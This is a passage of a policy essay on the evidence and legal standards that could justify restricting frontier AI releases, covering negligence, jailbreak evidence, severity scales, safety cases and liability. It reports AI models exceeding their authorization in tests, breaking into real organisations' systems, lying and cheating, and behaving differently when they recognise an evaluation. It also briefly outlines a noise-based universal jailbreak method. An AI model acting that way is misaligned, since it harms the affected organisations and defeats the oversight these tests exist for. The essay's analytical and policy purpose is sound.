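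Google has faced a similar complaint. Its framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, reports how Google responded to questions about an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think. A spokesperson first said that the update ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further evaluations had shown the update to be safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later with separate safety documentation, from which Model Republic inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, Google's first answer was misleading. But if Google ran the further evaluations before launch, it may still have kept its promise to test, and the fault would lie in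 what it told the public.

### How much the frameworks promise

These disputes are hard to settle partly because the frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each developer a score and a written reason for each criterion. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks).

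Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a developer may do more or less than it has promised, so the low scores do not show that developers take only a fifth of the precautions they should. They also acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective, and the benchmark comes from earlier work by one of them. The grades predate OpenAI's May 2026 framework. They are better evidence about accountability than about precautions, because an outsider can rarely prove that a company broke a promise to take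 a step "as appropriate".

A law that punishes broken promises gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken its promise, while a rival that promises two and runs both has not, even though the first company took more care. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low standard because a company only has to adopt a plan it chooses and be honest about it.

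*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, offers a reasonable defence of the law. It argues that developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify it. Governments could learn enough from this to write better rules later. Until then, a broken promise is good evidence that a company is unreliable, but weak evidence about whether it took enough care.

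### The negligence test

The best-known American legal answer to how much care is enough comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor with five other barges. A tanker's propeller made a hole in its hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant should have been on board but had been away for 21 hours. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was there to notice the leak.

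Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner's duty to take precautions depends on three quantities. P is the probability that the barge will break away, L is the gravity of the resulting injury, and B is the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

B < P × L

Under Hand's formula, a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Hand applied the formula without figures. He noted that the harbour was crowded in wartime, that the January days were short and that crews were constantly moving barges, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. He also counted the attendant's loss of freedom as part of the burden, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

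An invented example shows how the test would apply to a model. Suppose that another month of testing before release would cost $40 million, and would cut the chance of a $30 billion harm from 1.0% to 0.8%. The total expected harm is 1.0% of $30 billion, or $300 million, but the testing would remove only part of it:

(1.0% − 0.8%) × $30 billion = $60 million

The month of testing prevents $60 million of expected harm for $40 million, so skipping it would be careless. But reasonable care does not require every precaution that would reduce the danger. Suppose a second month would also cost $40 million but would cut the chance of harm only from 0.8% to 0.7%. It would prevent $30 million of expected harm, less than it costs, so a reasonable developer could skip it.

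The burden of testing should include what users and the developer lose from the delay. If the model would have helped defenders repair their software during that month, the burden is higher than $40 million. The harm should likewise include losses to people who never used the model.

### Why the numbers are hard to find

In the invented example, the answer changes if the first month of testing lowers the chance of harm by less than about 0.13 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small difference for a frontier model. An airline regulator can study decades of accidents, but no such record exists for the worst harms from AI, and building one by trial and error would be too harmful.

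Part of the difficulty is that what a model can do depends on the prompts and tools people give it, and Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for anticipating its misuse immature. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. Tests can also leave out real-world obstacles. One of the three used on GPT-5.3-Codex simulates an attack on a network, but OpenAI acknowledges that it lacks the defences and monitoring that might disrupt a real attack. That test could therefore exaggerate the danger, while a test that fails to draw out a model's full ability would understate it.

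The probability of harm also depends on how many attackers want to use the model and how quickly defenders repair the flaws it finds. The value of another month of testing is even more uncertain, because a developer would have to predict what problems the testers will discover and whether it could fix them.

When the possible harm is very large, whoever picks the figures can also justify almost any precaution. If they assume a possible loss of $100 trillion, a precaution that lowers its probability by one in a million is worth $100 million. They can dismiss the same precaution by picking a probability ten times smaller. A government that relies on such a calculation should publish its assumptions and show how far the result depends on them.

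The formula remains useful when a precaution takes little effort. A developer that has a working set of tests but releases a substantially changed model without running them is careless, even if nobody knows the exact probability of harm. So is a developer that ignores a credible warning it could have checked in an afternoon. When a precaution is burdensome and its value is doubtful, the formula mostly helps people see which number they disagree about.

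### Whether industry custom settles the matter

A court that cannot calculate the right level of care may look at what other companies do. Hand had considered this kind of evidence 15 years before the barge case, in a lawsuit over two tugs. In March 1928 the tugs, each towing three barges of coal, met a gale off New Jersey and each lost a barge. They had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the warnings that should have led them to take shelter. Only one towing line on that coast supplied its tugs with receivers. The others left this to the crews, some of whom brought their own.

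In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) refused to treat common practice as the measure of care, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. Courts have the last word, and some precautions are, in the words later courts quote from the Second Circuit, "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Hand still thought that common practice is prudent in most cases, and in the barge case he left open whether custom should decide if an attendant had to stay aboard at night.

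Industry custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not proof of it. It counts most heavily against a developer that omits a precaution its rivals take, because their practice shows that the precaution is feasible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best commitment any developer had made on each criterion. The gap was widest in governance, where companies can borrow from older industries, and narrowest in risk analysis, where many methods are still being developed.

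When a whole industry omits a precaution, a court has to ask whether the precaution would have worked. Radio receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable, and their benefit to a tug at sea was obvious. Some AI precautions are similar, such as testing the version of a model that the company will release. Others are still research projects. The grading found that most developers describe only open research directions for reducing loss-of-control risk. A developer is hardly careless for not using a method that nobody has made work yet, but it may be careless if it releases a model whose safety depends on such a method.

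Industry custom is also a poor guide if companies set it by watching each other. Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released. This is a reasonable way to estimate marginal risk, but it could let standards fall across the industry without any one company appearing careless.

A version of the argument from custom has appeared in California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging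 Face hack*, OpenAI answered that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

No court has ruled on the allegations, and they concern internal testing, so they would not by themselves justify restricting a release. But the first part of OpenAI's answer, that other labs have the same problem, is weak by Hand's standard. It shows that the problem is difficult, but not that OpenAI took the precautions open to it, such as watching its experiments closely enough to notice a cyberattack that, by the state's account, lasted two and a half days. OpenAI deserves credit for the later improvements, but they cannot show that its care was adequate in July.

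### A careful developer with a dangerous model

Suppose the developer in the invented example pays for the first month of testing, reasonably skips the second and releases the model. It has taken every testing precaution worth its cost, but the release still carries a 0.8% chance of a $30 billion harm, an expected loss of $240 million.

Holding back a dangerous model is also a precaution. The negligence test requires it if the benefits of release are worth less than $240 million, and permits release if they are worth more. But the developer has to estimate those benefits itself, and it may honestly value them more highly than the government does.

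Good testing can also reveal a danger that the developer does not yet know how to fix. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", as quoted in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). Releasing the model anyway would not have made the tests any less thorough, so critics would have had to object to the decision to release it.

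A government can therefore have grounds to restrict a model whose developer did nothing wrong. In that case, it should cite the danger and not accuse the developer of carelessness. An unnecessary accusation damages the developer's reputation and starts an argument about its conduct. If the developer wins that argument, it may seem entitled to release a model that is still dangerous.

### A careless developer with a harmless model

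Suppose a developer releases a new model without any of its usual tests, and outside testers later find that it gives attackers nothing they did not already have. If the developer had good reason beforehand to think the model harmless, for instance because it was a smaller version of one already tested, skipping expensive tests may have been reasonable, though it could still have broken a rule or a promise. The case is difficult only if, for all the developer knew, the model might have been dangerous, and the developer was lucky that it wasn't.

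The best reason to restrict an untested model is that nobody knows whether it is harmless when the government has to decide. The developer created that uncertainty by not testing, and can usually remove it at a known cost. This supports holding the model back until somebody has run the missing tests, but not after the model has passed them. The reason is weak from the start if the model is plainly less capable than others already on the market.

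Deterrence is a reason to act even after the model has proved harmless. If developers face consequences only when a careless release causes harm, some will take the risk. The law punishes drunk drivers who get home safely for much the same reason. But a fine can deter a company without taking a useful model away from its customers, provided the fine is large enough. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while the developer in the invented example would save $40 million by skipping a month of testing. A government that can impose only small fines might be tempted to restrict the model as punishment, but it would do better to ask the legislature for larger fines.

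Fairness to competitors is a third possible reason. A company that skips required tests saves money and reaches the market sooner than rivals that ran them, and if it goes unpunished because its model happened to be harmless, the rivals will regret complying. This reason applies only if the same requirement covered everyone and the company knew of it in advance. When each developer writes its own framework, enforcing them all equally can be unfair, because a company that promised more tests can face a penalty for skipping one that its rival never promised to run. Under a common rule, a government can remove most of the unfair advantage by making the company run the tests it skipped and pay a penalty that reflects what it gained by skipping them.

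## What evidence should be required

To restrict a model, a government needs evidence of how dangerous the model is. If the government also accuses the developer of carelessness, it needs evidence of what the developer did before release. Most people who can supply either kind of evidence have something to gain or lose from the decision.

### Who supplies the evidence

The developer knows the most about its model because it has the version without safeguards, the test records and the internal arguments about whether to release. It also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 post announcing the model, describes a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what its instructions allow. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did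 so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The result suggests that OpenAI had made progress on this failure, but the company designed the test after the attack and knew what it was looking for. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Developers are more believable when they report something embarrassing. Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cyber tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet during testing and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Outsiders could not have searched those records, and a developer that has found no problems may not have looked for any.

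A company may also have reasons not to look for risks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite a warning from legal scholars that fear of lawsuits can deter companies from documenting risks, because the documents could later help prove negligence. If officials treat missing records as a sign that nothing went wrong, they reward companies for not keeping any.

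Government testers have no product to sell, and they may know from secret intelligence what attackers are trying to do. But they work for politicians, and under voluntary schemes they depend on developers for access. They often publish neither their methods nor their results, as with CAISI's tests of Fable 5.

Independent researchers can test several companies' models in the same way. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while the estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each under $300. This is useful evidence about relative care, though FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many developers and needs their cooperation. It published the results four weeks after Anthropic had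 added its new filter, so they are weak evidence of how well Fable 5 was protected in June. A model can also withstand one set of attacks and still be insecure. Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, note that someone has found a universal jailbreak that gets cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers gain attention from dramatic findings, which is a reason to check their work. A bigger problem is that their findings may never reach the government. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of weapons-related jailbreaks but require researchers to sign agreements that forbid disclosure without the company's consent, even after a fix. Other companies offer no proper channel. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions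 for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Staff who speak out are often the best source on carelessness, because they know which tests the company skipped and who objected. Someone testing the finished model can rarely discover this. But an employee may see only part of a decision, or may have a grievance against a manager. Dated documents, such as a test plan or a written objection, are more persuasive than recollections.

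Rivals and business customers have the skill to find serious flaws, but rivals also profit if a competitor's product disappears. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 was more credible than a pure rival's would have been because Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. Amazon told Axios that governments often ask its advice on security risks because it is a leading cloud provider. Officials can ask for the exact prompts and outputs and repeat the test, and if the attack works for them too, the motive for reporting it matters little.

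Incidents after release show how people use a model in practice, which no test can, but they come too late for the first victims and are easy to misread. An attacker who used a model might have succeeded without it, so investigators have to establish what the model contributed. A lack of reported incidents in the first few days proves very little, because a careful attacker would need time to prepare and would try to avoid notice.

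### What a jailbreak proves

Jailbreaks are the most common evidence in these disputes, and their value is easy to overestimate. A finding supports an accusation only if it is more likely when the accusation is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, makes this exact. Let D mean that a model's safeguards are seriously deficient, S that they are sound, and E that testers have made a particular finding. Then

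P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / [P(E | D) × P(D) + P(E | S) × P(S)]

P(D), the prior, is the probability an official would give to the safeguards being deficient before considering the new finding. P(E | D) is the probability of making the finding if the safeguards are deficient. The official wants to know P(D | E), the probability that the safeguards are deficient given the finding.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of frontier models have seriously deficient safeguards, and that testers find a narrow jailbreak in 90% of those models and in 60% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are deficient and 45 of these yield a narrow jailbreak. So do 570 of the 950 sound models. The probability that a model with a narrow jailbreak is deficient is therefore

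45 / (45 + 570) ≈ 7%

Finding this flaw has raised the probability that the model is badly protected only from 5% to 7%, because most well-protected models have the flaw too. An official who hears only that 90% of badly protected models have it may think the finding is damning.

Now suppose testers find a universal jailbreak in 50% of deficient models and 2% of sound ones. That gives 25 deficient models and 19 sound ones:

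25 / (25 + 19) ≈ 57%

A universal jailbreak is much stronger evidence that a model is deficient than a narrow one, even though testers find universal jailbreaks in fewer of the deficient models. Testers are 25 times as likely to find a universal jailbreak in a deficient model as in a sound one, but only 1.5 times as likely to find a narrow one.

The prior matters too. If officials already knew the developer had skipped its usual tests, they might reasonably start at 20%. The narrow jailbreak would then raise the probability to 27%, and the universal one would raise it to 86%.

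Several findings can make a stronger case than one, but only if they are independent. Using the invented figures, the probability would rise from 5% to about 37% if the six companies that reportedly got past Fable 5's safeguards had each independently found a different narrow jailbreak. If all six had repeated one technique, it would rise only to about 7%, because the reports after the first would just confirm that the technique worked.

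The weakest assumption in the example is that testers find universal jailbreaks in only 2% of sound models, since that rate depends on how good the testers are. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. AISI had developed a powerful method in February. The attacker takes harmful prompts that the model refuses and adds random noise to them until some get through. The attacker then gradually removes the noise while adjusting the attack text to keep the share that gets through high. By the end, the prompts read normally and the model still answers them.

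If experts with such tools could break 30% of sound models, a universal jailbreak would raise the probability of serious deficiency to only 8%. Anyone reporting a jailbreak should therefore state how much skill, time and money it took. A universal jailbreak is alarming if an amateur can find it in an afternoon, but it may be a sign of good safeguards if finding it takes a government laboratory a month.

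### Grading a jailbreak

Companies and officials had no agreed way of rating jailbreaks when the dispute over Fable 5 began. Soon after the model returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

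The CJS scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero.

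The assessor adds the scores to reach a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can raise this level but not lower it, and might raise it if a narrow technique has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessor rates it CJS-0 and stops scoring.

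Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show that a jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can already do. In the example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and gets it to find the flaw. The jailbreak is serious in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today it scores zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

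This is the right way to measure marginal risk, but the result depends heavily on one judgement about capability gain. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could match what Amazon got out of Fable 5, Amazon's jailbreak scores zero for capability gain and the other three axes don't matter. If the technique would also have worked on hard, unfamiliar code, the score could be much higher. The scale is useful because it shows both sides which question to settle first, but officials would still have to run the tests.

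Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it had argued that the jailbreak was minor, and the scale favours that argument. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the project but point out that developers have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstand attack. They want published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects to companies owning a scale that rates their own products, and prefers that an industry standards body own it. The newsletter's author helped found a competing scheme at one such body, OWASP, but the objection is still sound.

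Resilient Cyber also argues that the scale leaves out context. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers. The software industry made a similar mistake when it used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines. A government that automatically restricted models at CJS-3 would risk repeating the mistake.

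Unlike the draft, the alternative in the CNAS brief covers whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation, or a lengthy task that the model carries out by itself. This matters for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble Anthropic's axes. Wider support makes a common scale more likely, but developers are still writing it.

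### Whether recall over a narrow jailbreak would halt every release

Anthropic argued in June that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no frontier developer could release anything new. The argument's premises are that every frontier model has narrow jailbreaks and that the government's standard was the mere existence of one.

The first premise is well supported. The security testing company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts at the 1.4% rate would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Resilient Cyber also describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every possible adversarial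 prompt.

A developer could make a model very hard to misuse by having it refuse almost everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of model safety, therefore scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones.

The second premise is doubtful. Some officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which would have halted releases, but David Sacks objected to the bypass because the model behind it was exceptionally powerful. On this view, a weak model with a narrow jailbreak can stay on the market, while a model as capable as Mythos has to meet a stricter standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, applies the same principle to the whole industry. Under it, the government would define hazard levels and require stronger safeguards at each higher level. The proposal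 compares these levels to the categories the US Energy Department uses for nuclear facilities.

The principle is sound, but it doesn't fully answer Anthropic's objection. If every new frontier model soon reaches the level of Mythos, a rule that forbids narrow jailbreaks at that level will block the release of all of them. Also, if a narrow jailbreak unlocks only what a small, cheap model already offers, the power of the jailbroken model doesn't make it more harmful. A stricter standard for a stronger model should therefore cover how much dangerous ability an attacker can get out of it, how much effort and money that takes, and how quickly the developer would notice.

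Vassilev's proof supports caution as much as it supports Anthropic. If no safeguards can be perfect, a developer has to show that a model is acceptably safe with imperfect ones, and some models may be too dangerous to release that way. Anthropic answered that its layers of defence reduced Fable 5's risks to about the level of models already deployed across the industry. That is the right claim to make, and officials can test it.

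### How far to trust tests before release

Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

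A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. This possibility mainly weakens evidence about loss of control, where testers want to know what the model will do on its own. It has less effect on tests of external filters, which block or pass a request whether or not the model recognises a test. In a technical report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum expects that developers may increasingly have to consider model abilities that could make the assessments unreliable.

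Refusals can make a score understate a model's ability, because a model that declines a dangerous question gets no credit for knowing the answer. OpenAI corrects for this by counting refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate but can overstate the model's ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of that model's system card on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the few large jumps in the model's biology scores probably resulted from this adjustment. An official comparing two models should ask for the scores with and without the adjustment.

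Passing every trial is also weaker evidence of safety when there were few trials. If a model completes 100 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for minor errors, but it is little reassurance about a model that will carry out millions of tasks.

Short testing windows add to the uncertainty, though testers' skill can matter more than time. The outsiders who spent over 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's filters found no universal jailbreak. But according to CNAS, AISI took only hours to develop a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model used tools. Who did the testing is therefore the most important detail, and a developer that reports only the number of hours leaves it out.

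Sometimes the best testers get no access before release. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported that AISI would not get to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, all released on September 22. Politico's sources attributed this to the White House's request, since dropped, that American authorities test new models first. A government cannot fairly hold a missing test against a developer if the government itself asked the developer not to run it, but the missing test still leaves uncertainty about the model.

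### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is acceptably safe for a stated use. It provides the reasoning for why the model is safe enough to release, which test results alone do not. The developer begins with an overall claim, such as that a hosted model will not give attackers much more help than they can already get. The developer then divides this into smaller claims, such as that filters block nearly all dangerous requests and that staff will quickly catch what gets through, and gives evidence for each.

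Anthropic produced something close to this for an earlier set of safeguards, called ASL-3. Its report sets out the threats, the planned safeguards, the evidence that they work and an overall judgement that they are sufficient. It also explains how the company will check that the argument still holds.

A safety case lets both sides in a dispute see which claim they disagree about. With one for Fable 5, officials could have asked which step Amazon's finding had disproved. The finding would have disproved nothing if the case had already assumed that attackers would find narrow jailbreaks, but a single example would have disproved a claim that no one could get exploit code out of the model.

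A safety case can fail because the developer overlooks a danger. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The evidence may also concern the wrong version of a system. Anthropic's ASL-3 report, for example, draws some of its results from people attacking earlier versions of the filters. Finally, the safety case may not define "safe enough". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, found that their frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

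Layers of defence can fail together, so developers should not assume that their failures are independent. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and later monitoring misses 10%. If the failures are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous requests escape both. But a disguise good enough to fool the filter may also fool the monitoring, in which case the figure is close to 1%. The developer wants its safety case to succeed and may not look hard for such connections, so someone else should try to find flaws in it before officials rely on it.

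### How much proof, and who must supply it

A standard of proof is the degree of confidence a decision-maker needs before acting, and American law has several. Reasonable suspicion, which police need to stop someone briefly, requires specific facts, not just a hunch. Most civil lawsuits require a preponderance of the evidence, which means a claim is more likely true than false. Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable, and courts require it before a state can permanently end someone's parental rights. In the invented example, the universal jailbreak's 57% would meet the preponderance standard but not the clear and convincing one, and the narrow jailbreak's 7% would meet neither.

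What the government has to prove matters just as much. Nobody can offer clear and convincing evidence that a release will cause a catastrophe, because even a very dangerous model may never cause one. But officials can prove that an attack works, that it unlocks abilities attackers could not easily get elsewhere, and that existing defences would not stop those attackers. The acceptable level of risk then depends on how large the harm could be.

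The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. It should normally fall on the government, because the government is imposing the restriction. But the developer holds most of the records. A fair arrangement is for the government to give specific grounds for concern, after which the developer must produce its relevant test results. If it refuses, or never ran the tests, officials may reasonably assume the results would have been unfavourable.

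Governments should use two standards of evidence. Reasonable suspicion of a severe danger should be enough for a short hold, perhaps two weeks, so that officials can act while they are still checking a serious warning. A lasting ban should require clear and convincing evidence, so that officials cannot ban a product on little more than a rumour.

The stronger reason for this is that officials can use a short hold to gather evidence. The usual reason, that a short hold does less damage if it turns out to be a mistake, is true but insufficient, since a two-week hold also prevents only two weeks of harm. During the hold, officials can repeat the attack, try it on other models and grade what it unlocks, as CNAS recommends. AISI's experience suggests that skilled testers can do much of this in days. If officials still lack strong evidence when the hold ends, they should no longer be able to cite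 a lack of time.

Under these standards, Amazon's report gave officials an arguable case for a brief hold on Fable 5 because it was specific, came from a credible source, and concerned an unusually capable model. Commerce's own tests had reportedly found no significant concerns, which counted against a hold. The report fell far short of justifying a lasting ban. Reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that many of the security experts who had seen the report considered the government's response an overreaction.

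The serious objection to requiring little evidence for a short hold is that officials will keep renewing it. They will be blamed if they allow a release that later causes harm, while few people will notice the benefits lost during another two-week delay. Repeated holds could then amount to a ban that nobody had to justify. A hold should therefore expire automatically, and officials should be able to extend it only once, on new evidence that makes serious danger more likely than not. After that, they would have to meet the standard for a ban or allow the release.

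Even a firm limit would not stop officials from using a hold as leverage. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days and ended in an agreement that also covered Anthropic's future models. A developer losing customers every day may accept such terms before anyone has tested the evidence against it. If officials had to publish their findings when a hold ends, even after a settlement, the public could at least see whether the original suspicion was right.

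## The argument from risk to outsiders

Evidence that a model is dangerous is not enough to justify stopping its release. Governments let people ride motorcycles and climb mountains, mostly because the danger falls on those who choose it. The usual argument for restricting a frontier model is that much of the danger falls on other people. In full, it runs:

1. Releasing a frontier model exposes people to a risk they never agreed to.
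2. If the model does harm, its developer will bear only part of the loss.
3. Weak safety care makes harm more likely, or leaves everyone unsure how likely it is.
4. A government can prevent harm better by acting before a release than after it.
5. A government may therefore restrict a release when safety care is weak.

The conclusion also depends on the restriction doing less harm than it prevents, since a delay harms people who would have used the model. Even setting that aside, each of the four premises holds only in some cases.

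### People who never agreed

Unlike a model's customers, the people an attacker might harm with it, such as a hospital's patients, haven't accepted its terms, get nothing in return and have no say in whether its developer releases it. Experts fear that attackers could use the most advanced models to break into banks, hospitals and government systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

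Lack of consent is not enough to justify a restriction, though, because people face many risks in ordinary life that they never agreed to. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and most people accept this because they benefit from roads, the risk from any one driver is small, and drivers have to pass a test. Outsiders can benefit from frontier models too, for instance when a hospital uses one to repair its software.

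Outsiders' lack of consent does show that sales are a poor guide to whether a release is worthwhile. A customer deciding whether to subscribe considers what the model will do for them and has little reason to think about a stranger's exposure to cyberattacks. Somebody has to weigh the strangers' interests, and an elected government has a better claim to do it than the company selling the model. The government's claim is weaker when the strangers live abroad and cannot vote for it.

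### Who would pay for the harm

In the earlier invented example, a month of testing costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a $30 billion harm by 0.2 percentage points. A developer that cared only about its own money would compare that cost with the damages it expects to avoid:

0.2% × q × (the smaller of L and A)

L is the harm, A is the most the developer could pay, and q is the chance that the victims sue and win. If the developer could pay the full $30 billion and would certainly lose in court, testing saves it $60 million on average, which is more than the testing costs. If it could pay only $15 billion, or had an even chance of escaping liability, testing saves it $30 million on average, which is less than the testing costs. The developer will pay for the month of testing only if it expects to bear at least $20 billion, or two-thirds, of the harm.

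Opponents of restriction sometimes answer that the law should make developers pay for the harm they cause and leave release decisions to them. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared this approach with safety rules that governments set in advance. He identified four things that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

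Liability leaves decisions to the company, which helps when the company understands the risk better than officials do. Frontier developers know more about their own models and what each precaution would cost, but this advantage is smaller than it looks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what an AI system can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it. Governments may also know more than developers about potential attackers.

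The threat of damages stops deterring a company once the harm exceeds what the company owns, because a bankrupt company loses no more from a huge disaster than from a large one. The biggest developers are rich enough to pay for many harms. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. It could probably pay for a $30 billion harm. But a pandemic that began with a model's help could cost trillions of dollars, more than any developer could pay.

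The best reason to doubt that liability is enough is that the developer may escape a lawsuit. The victim of a cyberattack may never find out who was responsible, let alone which model the attacker used. A victim who does find out may still have to prove that the attack would have failed without the model, and a court may decide that the blame belongs to the attacker. The developer's records could help if the model is hosted, but the developer has no records of an attacker running downloaded weights on a private computer.

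Liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts have little to do until somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to examine harmless releases as well as dangerous ones. In 2024, Belfield expected the regulatory burden to be light, since only a few companies could train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Releases have since become more frequent. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in a single month. Reviews would still be cheap compared with a $30 billion harm, though the delays they cause might be expensive.

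Liability therefore works reasonably well for harms that victims can trace and a developer can afford to pay for, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, but badly for the catastrophes that most worry governments. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little to set the right level of care and companies can escape part of their liability.

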